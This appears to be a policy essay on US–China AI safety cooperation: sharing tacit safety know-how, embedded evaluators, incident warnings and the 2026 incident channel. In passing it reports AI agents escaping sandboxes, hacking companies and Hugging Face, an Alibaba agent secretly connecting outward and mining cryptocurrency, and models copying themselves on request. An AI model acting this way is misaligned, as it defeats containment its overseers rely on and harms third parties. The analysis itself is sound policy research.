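Around 1980, for example, physicists in Moscow measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set ringing. Western laboratories could not match their figures for about 20 years, until physicists in Glasgow worked alongside a visitor from the Moscow group. The sociologist Harry Collins, who observed them, explained in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) that the thread holding the crystal needed a trace of grease. The visitor sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose, a detail physicists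 would not normally publish.

Papers also leave out details that researchers could easily have written down. A company may keep a detail secret, think it too obvious to mention, or never record it. Publishing more would fill those gaps, but sharing tacit knowledge requires contact between researchers.

### From a paper to a working safeguard

Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles, shows how much a good paper can convey. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published it in December 2022. They began with a helpful model that would explain, for instance, how to break into a neighbour's wireless network. They had the model criticise its own answer using a principle picked at random from a list of 16, then rewrite the answer. They trained the model on these rewritten answers. Next, the model wrote two answers to each question, and another model chose the one that better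 fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a scoring model, whose scores guided the rest of the training.

"Constitutional AI" (Bai et al., 2022) includes the principles used in training and reports some practical lessons. The judging model was overconfident when it reasoned before choosing, so the researchers limited its confidence to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than 20% to 80%. When they trained for too long, the resulting model lectured users or added stock phrases of reassurance. A skilled team can reproduce the basic method from these details, and Microsoft Research Asia understood the method well enough to try to improve it.

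A company that wants to use the method in a product also needs to know what proportion of safety examples to mix with the code, mathematics and conversation in its model's training data. With too few, the model helps with attacks, and with too many, it refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process. The right proportion depends on the rest of the training data, so it changes from one model to the next.

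Failed attempts are also valuable, and researchers seldom publish them. Suppose a method involves ten choices that the paper doesn't mention, each with three sensible options. There are 59,049 combinations, but someone who knows the right option for five of the choices has only 243 left. Engineers wouldn't try every combination, but a colleague who remembers what failed can still save them many training runs.

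Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to use without stronger safeguards, but people have to judge whether a model has those abilities. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A Chinese developer could copy the wording of that threshold without learning how Anthropic applies it.

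Judging whether a result is credible also takes experience. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Another reason was METR's earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Someone new to this kind of evidence might have accepted the result.

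The last gap is staffing. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. A paper on a monitoring system usually gives the share of bad behaviour the system catches, but a company also needs to decide how many people will read the alerts and who may stop a training run overnight.

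### What developers publish and withhold

American developers usually publish a system card with each new model, which describes the model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, often talks to staff at AI companies who read rivals' system cards, risk reports and papers to learn how those rivals approach alignment training and monitoring. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that these documents would be more useful if they contained more practical detail. These readers already want to improve their safety work and have plenty of money, so the missing detail is an obstacle for them.

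Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Secrecy about training is common. Stanford CRFM's 2025 transparency index gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found them most secretive about topics such as training data and computing power. The researchers had changed some of the questions, so the drop doesn't reflect a change in openness alone.

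METR's reports give a better idea of what companies withhold, because METR states whether redactions affected its conclusions.

| What METR studied | What readers couldn't see | Effect on METR's conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | Details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report | None |
| Misalignment risks from AI agents inside four American companies, early 2026 | Little that mattered, except where METR noted it | Little |
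| How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR could still publish its main conclusions, but not most of the best evidence for them |

Lucas Sato of METR listed the GPT-5 redactions in an online comment. The second row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The third study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described the redactions in it as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

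The redactions were much heavier for research speed than for misbehaviour. This suggests that companies can publish a good deal of evidence about misbehaviour without helping rivals build better models. The comparison is rough, because the terms of the three studies may have differed.

Anthropic keeps its unpublished safety know-how from OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek. Even if the American government decided that sharing such know-how with China was a good idea, companies would still have commercial reasons to refuse.

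Public wording can also hide how close a judgement was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. A foreign developer who read only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

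### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to a Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Sizov (2026). Anthropic encourages staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of these arrangements let outsiders see material that they may not publish.

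| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited by agreed rules, for four months | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
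| Other limits | Anthropic can't veto publication | No information from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No published results about models OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI must approve the embedded staff and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. All three evaluators can tell the public about the effect of redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of its agreement.

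Much tacit know-how passes through conversation, but an OpenAI rule bars Apollo's team from sharing outside the team what it learns from talking to engineers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo on the rule. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but considers the access well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

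Evaluators in earlier reviews learned a lot by asking questions. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the unpublished evidence it received included written answers and interviews with key employees. For the February 2026 report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and still asked more than two dozen questions about specific parts. These reviews are only indirect evidence of what another developer would need to ask, because METR was checking an argument about risk rather than trying to build a safeguard.

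### Nuclear safety and the need for contact

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with other nuclear powers. Early permissive action links were simple enough that Americans could explain the idea to the Soviet Union without revealing how their own weapons worked. More complex systems have to fit the weapon they protect, so sharing them requires close, repeated exchanges between weapons scientists, which mistrust and secrecy can block. RAND attributes the failure to share such technology with China and Pakistan partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts. American officials also feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, an early example of concern about risk compensation.

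The difference between simple and complex technology also applies to AI. Google's lesson about hiding a model's reasoning from the scoring process can be explained in a sentence, like the basic idea of a permissive action link. A system that monitors thousands of AI agents has to fit one company's software, staff and models, so outsiders can't easily explain how to build one without seeing them.

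Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Nuclear weapons scientists worked in closed government laboratories, while American and Chinese AI researchers write papers together, attend the same conferences and can download the same models. This should make AI know-how easier to pass on. But a method that makes AI more reliable often makes it more useful too, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the explosion bigger. AI methods also change within months, so anything learned in a single visit would soon be out of date.

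Suppose a Chinese engineer asks an American colleague why safety training has made her model refuse harmless questions. To answer well, he needs to see her training data and settings and compare them with his own company's. These details also affect how capable a model becomes. An hour together might solve her problem but also teach her a lot about how his company trains its models. Sharing some of the most useful safety know-how may therefore require the kind of contact that reveals the most about how to build capable models.

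The problem is smaller for organisational know-how. An experienced manager can explain how to schedule people to read alerts, or how to run a drill for shutting down a misbehaving agent, without describing how the model was trained. Even so, the alerts a company worries about can give clues to what its models can do.

### Exchanges that leak less

Staff exchanges pass on the most know-how and are the hardest to control. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories ran an exchange on arms control and nuclear security from 1994 to 1999. They agreed on security rules beforehand and discussed general techniques rather than particular designs. The exchange ended anyway, after a congressional report accused China of stealing American weapons secrets. An AI company could copy some of OpenAI's rules for evaluators, such as approving each visitor and providing the computers. But OpenAI restricts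 even American nonprofits it chose itself, so it is unlikely to give a Chinese engineer similar access. American law may also treat what a foreign visitor sees as an export.

Rival states can test an open-weight model together without exposing a secret one. American and Chinese testers could test the same downloaded model for hacking ability. If one team gets it to complete 20% of the tasks and the other 45%, the teams can compare their work to find out why. The weaker team would learn how to test better, but the stronger team would reveal some elicitation techniques, which may also work on newer models. The two sides could limit this by using an older model and techniques that are already public, but the exercise would then teach them less about problems that appear only in the most capable systems.

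A neutral institute could study companies in both countries from the inside and pass on general lessons without revealing their source. METR did part of this among commercial rivals in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. But all four companies are American, and an institute trusted by both Washington and Beijing would be harder to set up and an obvious target for spies. Cotra writes that people have tried sharing evidence privately among AI laboratories and found it very difficult, even without a national rivalry.

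Organisers of expert talks can limit leaks by choosing the subjects in advance. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes spreading technical knowledge from unintentionally disclosing how capable a country's AI is. A participant who describes what their laboratory is working on may reveal how advanced it is, even without explaining any methods. Others may disclose this deliberately to build trust.

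Guest and Williams suggest topics such as lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). These are largely organisational know-how. Unlike RAND, they would also allow some technical subjects, such as detecting unusual behaviour, discouraging models from seeking power and keeping several AI systems safe when they interact. They would even share technical details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned system evade oversight.

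A topic list can't prevent spying on attendees, a risk Guest and Williams leave out of their analysis. They also don't weigh the risk of leaks against the benefit of fewer accidents. A two-day meeting is too short to teach someone to run a monitoring team. But such talks can start before the two countries trust each other. According to Brookings (2026), its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University has depended on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

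Developers could also publish more of what they know, including failed experiments, the settings they tried and the reasons they doubted a result. Collins suggested that scientists report how hard an experiment was, so that others know whether to persist when they fail. Cotra wants outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly because competitors learn about each other's work mainly through public documents. But METR, one such evaluator, left its prompts and code out of its report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the report had an appendix on methods. Publishing avoids a risky meeting, but it gives the information to every rival at once.

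### Is willingness the real obstacle?

One could reply that published work already contains enough to build safeguards, and that Chinese developers who leave them out do so because they have little reason to add them. Chinese developers have built models only months behind the American frontier without working inside American companies, and Z.ai has made one of its models fairly resistant to hijacking. Chinese companies also run political filters on a huge scale, so they know how to choose thresholds, review doubtful cases and staff a filtering system.

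This argument is convincing for misuse filters but weaker for research on loss of control. Running a censorship system doesn't teach developers how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions, or whether a test for this can be trusted. Even American developers are still working this out, and most of their experience is recent and unpublished. Chinese developers could therefore lack the willingness to filter misuse and the know-how to study loss of control.

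An experiment could measure how much personal contact adds to a published paper. Researchers could give 20 university teams the same paper on a monitoring method and the same open-weight model, and let half of the teams also spend a week with the people who wrote the paper. If the teams with only the paper did about as well as the others, contact would add little for that method. The experiment would not require any American or Chinese company to reveal a secret. However, a method that works on a small model in a university might still be hard to use in a large company.

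Chinese regulation could test at full scale whether Chinese developers mainly lack willingness or know-how. If Beijing required them to stop their models from helping with hacking, and they succeeded within a few months without foreign advice, willingness would have been the main obstacle. If they put serious effort and money into it and still made mistakes that American companies had learned to avoid years earlier, a shortage of know-how would be the better explanation.

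## Warnings about dangerous capabilities

A developer can act on a good warning the same day, while it may need months to learn how to run a monitoring system. If an American laboratory finds that its agents can break out of the closed environments most developers test in, a one-sentence warning to a Chinese laboratory could prevent an accident there, but it would also reveal something about how capable the American agents are.

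### What a warning can contain

Suppose an agent escapes from a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the outside, through a flaw in the server that supplies it with software. Its developer could tell a rival any of the following:

| What the sender discloses | Example | What the rival gains in safety | What the rival gains in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the danger exists | Agents can escape from a common type of sandbox | A reason to check its own sandboxes | Knowledge that an agent can do this |
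| How serious it is | It happened in 4 of 200 runs, and staff took three hours to notice | A sense of how urgently to act | A rough idea of how good the sender's model is |
| How the developer tested it | The tasks, tools and time the agent had | A way to measure its own models | Elicitation techniques, and tasks to train on |
| How it came about | The training behind the behaviour, and the flaw the agent used | A mistake to avoid | A way to reproduce the skill or the attack |
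| How to guard against it | A repair for the server and a monitor for odd connections | A ready-made solution | Clues to the flaw and to the sender's own systems |

Warning a rival that a capability is possible helps the rival most when nobody has shown that capability before, because it removes the risk of spending years on a dead end. Sandbox escapes have already been reported, so a rival would learn little from hearing of another one. A success rate reveals more, especially for an unreleased model, because it shows how far ahead the sender is.

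The part of a warning that would most help someone cause the danger is usually the explanation of how it came about. Google's case, in which it accidentally penalized its model's reasoning, was an exception because nobody would want to copy the mistake.

Advice on protection improves safety the most, but a detailed repair can reveal the flaw, as the published Firefox fixes did. Simple advice reveals much less. For example, cutting training runs off from the internet would stop many escapes, and recommending it would tell a rival almost nothing about the sender's models. A cautious sender could therefore name the danger, say roughly how serious it is, recommend a simple precaution and leave out the rest, though the recipient would then have to take the warning on trust.

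### When rivals learn how capable they both are

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine what happens when competitors learn each other's capability. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each has a research capability x, drawn at random from a known range, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance one for one, so a state's performance is k = x − s. The first state's chance of winning is

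e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant and m is decisiveness, which measures how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus enmity.

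Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for states that don't know even their own capability, states that know only their own, and states that know both. The race is never more dangerous in complete ignorance than when each state knows only its own capability. Learning the rival's capability can either raise or lower the risk. When the better performer always wins and enmity is 0.9, the model gives these chances of disaster:

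| Capabilities of the two states | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and 1.2 | 32% | 89% |
| 1.3 and 0.4 | 32% | 0% |

In the close race, the laggard is willing to cut its safety to 1%, so the leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own to 11%. In the unequal race, the leader can maintain full safety and still win. A leader that doesn't know its rival's capability behaves the same way in both races.

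Averaged across all possible pairs of states, the effect of mutual knowledge on risk depends on decisiveness (m). In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, mutual knowledge lowers the risk when m is below 6 and raises it when m is above 6. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development, when luck matters more, and high near the end of a race.

The paper illustrates the model with two episodes from 1957. The launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that the two countries were close in the space race, and Eisenhower then gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. In the missile race, by contrast, Khrushchev boasted, without showing any proof, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The Americans believed they were far behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Both episodes have other possible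 explanations, and neither tests the model.

China's lag of a few months looks more like a close race than an unequal one. If a small lead could decide that race, exchanging exact figures about unreleased models would be a mistake. If a small lead matters little, exchanging them should make both sides more careful.

However, the model's states already know how bad a disaster would be, so it leaves out the main purpose of a warning. In one extension, races become safer, or at least no more dangerous, as the average harm from a disaster rises. A warning should therefore encourage caution if it convinces a rival that a disaster would be worse than the rival had thought. Such a warning works best if it reveals a lot about the danger and little about the sender's progress. The model also takes each state's knowledge as given, so it can't show when a state would choose to warn or mislead its rival.

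### What American developers tell one another

American companies can exchange warnings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 it announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws in models, threats from people who try to misuse them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Outsiders can't see the messages, so they can't tell whether a typical one only names a danger or also explains how to produce it.

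In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some external safeguards turned off. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse, including work on biological weapons, more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes. Both companies published their results that August. Each received a competitor's assessment of its models without having to explain how it had trained them.

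In 2026 the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI Safety Newsletter*, covered AI companies' discussions about auditing each other that September.

Companies also publish some warnings. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. The report showed other developers what hackers could now do with AI agents. Some security researchers complained that it lacked the technical details defenders would need to recognise the attackers.

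Several public reports in 2026 described AI agents escaping containment. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Chinese developers distribute their open-weight models through Hugging Face, so they had a direct interest in the attack.

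### What Chinese developers receive and report

Chinese developers seem to have received only published warnings. There is no public record of an American company or agency giving one of them a confidential warning, although a private message might leave no trace. None of the Forum's 2025 members was Chinese. Testers published their findings on GLM-5.3's ability to attack browsers and their assessment of Kimi K3, so Z.ai and Moonshot could read about their own models.

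Mutual testing would also start out unequal. American companies can test Kimi or GLM without asking anyone, but a Chinese laboratory would need special permission to test Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

Chinese researchers have also issued warnings. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported that, when told to copy themselves, a model from Meta did so in 50% of trials and one from Alibaba in 90%. Both models are open-weight, so anyone could download them and repeat the experiment.

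A year later, researchers linked to Alibaba described an incident closer to the American ones. During training, an agent called ROME opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer and diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. The company's firewall flagged the activity. The researchers mentioned this in a long technical paper about training agents, where a warning is easy to miss. The paper still gave American developers a freely available account of what had gone wrong and of the need for tighter limits on an agent's connections.

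### The September 2026 incident channel

On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his government had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. His reason, quoted in ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), was that "moving from opaque to more transparency" was very important between the two leading AI powers. The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed AI issues. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and a day later Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

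Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at their summit in Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements. The White House announced both a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue is due "by November 2026". The Chinese statement is nearly identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI" and puts the next exchange "in November". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also refers to AI-related incidents.

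What the channel covers could depend on the meaning of "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use this term, which Trump prefers, for AI. The channel could cover a driverless car crash if the term is just another name for AI, but many accidents would fall outside it if the term means only the most advanced models.

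Bessent gave more detail in remarks the Treasury released on 11 November. He said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's own models, and that the governments also planned to exchange good practices for testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no starting date and didn't explain how officials would handle an alert. China's public summary doesn't mention the planned exchange of testing practices.

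As of 17 November, the American and Chinese governments had not said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, the United States could use an alert to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the break-in. But the bank would also want to know how to block the agent, and Beijing might demand logs that reveal how the agent works.

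Staffing affects whether anyone can answer such questions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the 2024 Geneva meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* suggests that the State Department could lead on the American side with CAISI's support. CAISI has the right expertise but few resources, and China has no single equivalent.

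The people who first learn of an incident will usually work for a company, and a government can't send a prompt alert about an incident its companies haven't reported to it. Lim and Kok identify private-sector involvement as missing.

### Would OpenAI's pause have qualified?

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the episode that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause began on the day Bessent announced his proposal and was still in force when the two presidents agreed to the channel.

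Whether OpenAI's incident would count depends on the threshold. Two possible rules give different answers for recent cases:

| Incident | Did the model get outside its intended environment? | Did it reach another government's systems? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model enters non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, June 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | None reported |
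| OpenAI research model gains limited internet access, September 2026 | Yes | None reported |
| Alibaba's agent connects to an outside computer, described in December 2025 | Yes | None reported |

Bessent first spoke of incidents that could affect national security. Limited internet access with no known victim would probably not meet that standard on its own. But an official could argue that the incident was serious because OpenAI responded by stopping work on its best models for 11 days. A rule covering every loss of containment would include the incident, but it would also require China to report cases like Alibaba's.

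Beijing would have learned from an immediate notice that a leading American developer had paused work. The pause lasted eleven days, about an eighth of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured for Anthropic's public model in December. An American official might have preferred to send the notice after OpenAI resumed work. Chinese developers would have lost little by the delay, because they could still have used the news to check their own training runs for open connections.

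The channel's two purposes therefore seem to call for different rules. To prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, a government should report within hours any agent that reaches the other country's systems. To help developers learn from accidents, it could report every serious loss of containment within a few weeks, after removing details about the model. OpenAI's incident fits the second rule much better than the first.

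### Why a rival might not believe a warning

Both governments have recently treated warnings about AI as ploys to benefit the other country. Trump called fears of an existential threat a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while Chinese leaders and state media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to keep the United States ahead.

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that a certain type of model is seriously dangerous. They expect the Americans to warn them 90% of the time if it is, and to send a false warning 30% of the time if it isn't, in order to slow China down. After a warning, the officials should put the chance of danger at 43%. False warnings are harder to send if the Americans have to include evidence that China can check. If this cut the false-warning rate to 3%, a warning should raise the chance to 88%. Warnings that leave out the test and the cause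 are safer to send, but they are harder to believe because China has less to check.

A sender can sometimes avoid this problem by demonstrating the danger on an open-weight model. An American tester who shows that a downloaded copy of Kimi can carry out an attack reveals nothing about unreleased American models, and Chinese officials can repeat the test. But open-weight models lag behind the most capable models, so the newest dangers may not appear in them yet.

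A developer can also support a warning by taking a precaution that delays its own work. OpenAI would be unlikely to pause training for 11 days just to frighten its competitors. If Chinese officials had a way to confirm that training had stopped, the pause would persuade them more than any statement about the danger.

A state may also send true warnings but withhold the most important ones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, similarly point out that a state sharing whole models could share an inferior one and keep a better one secret. With warnings, a state could report small incidents to seem honest and hide the one that exposes a serious weakness, because the recipient may use that information. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials said in July that safety talks give Washington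 insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who reads that will be less willing to describe a vulnerability.

### The remedies on offer

*Incident reporting* proposes a system meant to make honest reporting less risky for states. States would report incidents within 48 hours through secure national contact points. Each report would include a model card (a short description of the model) and describe the failure, its effects, whether the developer had contained it, and the follow-up. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, and a joint working group that includes developers would review the reports.

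Confidentiality and the absence of penalties remove some reasons to hide an incident, but states can still choose which incidents to report because the system is voluntary. The two-day deadline also suits sharing lessons better than handling emergencies, when a state may need to know sooner whether a rival has attacked a bank. The joint review would make reports more credible because developers could question each other, but answering might reveal details the sender wanted to withhold.

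*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise recommends that the two governments develop a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who meet several times a year can compare earlier warnings with what happened later, which gives each side a reason to protect its reputation. But China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024. A channel on AI could fail in the same way when relations are worst.

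Direct lines have failed in emergencies too. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They also quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who wants named contact points, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. He thinks rival states could set up such a system without strategic trust, as long as they recognize that they share vulnerabilities. This is plausible for clarifying an accident both sides can see, but less plausible for a warning about a danger only the sender has observed.

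Goldstein and Salib propose the most ambitious remedy, in which the two countries would merge leading laboratories into one and fund it until it was the best in the world. American and Chinese staff would see the same dangerous behaviour in the same model, so neither side would have to take the other's word for it. But each government could still run a secret laboratory, so the joint one would remove the credibility problem only for models built there. Both countries would also gain capabilities from it along with warnings.

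A more modest arrangement would start with incidents that are already public. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes cites, thinks cooperation could begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. For the Medicare, Hugging Face and Alibaba cases, each government could write the notice it would have sent or wanted to receive. That would show where their thresholds differ without requiring either side to disclose a new weakness.

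## Talks and plans for joint US–China research

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would let them report accidents to each other after they happen, while joint research could help prevent accidents. American and Chinese scientists and officials have been discussing AI safety since 2023. As far as the public record shows, they have mostly exchanged views about which dangers matter and have shared very little unpublished technical knowledge.

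### Meetings of scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at an English country house, where participants asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they listed things no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval, seeking power or deceiving its developers. In Venice, they called safety a global public good, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to agree on limits that outsiders could verify.

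None of these statements explains how to test for deception or power-seeking. A participant may well have described an unpublished experiment in conversation, but the organisers don't publish what was said. The meetings may also have influenced policy, since some signatories advise governments or work for frontier developers. China's 2025 AI safety framework lists loss of control as a risk, though its drafters could have got the idea from published papers instead.

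The Singapore Consensus came out of a larger meeting in April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of leading American developers and researchers from Tsinghua. It sorts open research problems into those about assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. The list can stop two laboratories from neglecting the same problem, and it gives a rival hardly any technical help because it only identifies gaps in knowledge.

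The International AI Safety Report is a survey of the evidence, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by about 100 experts. China was among some 30 countries that nominated members of its advisory panel, and Andrew Yao was a senior adviser. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, this time without the American government's backing. Because the experts summarise published research, the report gives officials in both countries the same facts to argue from without revealing secrets.

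### Geneva and Seoul

Governments have shared less. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued separate summaries, neither of which mentioned exchanging test methods or results. They announced no second round before Joe Biden left office.

At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks describing which risks from their models would be intolerable and how they would prevent them. The Chinese company Z.ai was one of them, and two others, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. Foreign developers could have learned something about Chinese safety practice from these companies' frameworks. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese.

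### The 2026 talks

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow reported that they had announced few details by July. Both governments had become more worried since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Over the summer, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, testers found an American model, Google's Gemini, and a Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3, acting outside the intended limits of safety evaluations.

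The first session took place during trade talks in September. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Three days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the session the two countries' first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no technical details about the session. The same round of talks also covered tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council.

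Including AI safety in the trade talks gave it the attention of senior officials, but neither the US Treasury nor China's trade negotiators test AI models. Linking the two also makes it easier for either side to hold up safety work over a dispute about tariffs or chips.

The Washington summit set up the standing AI dialogue, but neither government's summary of the summit mentions joint research. On 28 September China's foreign ministry said it would keep up exchanges through the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump has since opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That leaves the bilateral dialogue as the arrangement both governments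 accept.

Chinese negotiators apparently ran out of time in September. One person involved in the Chinese side of the talks said the two countries would take up specific problems in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster.

### Did the November session meet?

As of 5 December 2026, neither government had publicly said that the November session took place, so there is no public list of attendees and no published result.

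The available record ends in late November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on 11 November that the United States had begun its work with China by establishing the dialogue. Brookings scheduled an online discussion for 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, about how the two countries were moving forward. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the session as due in November.

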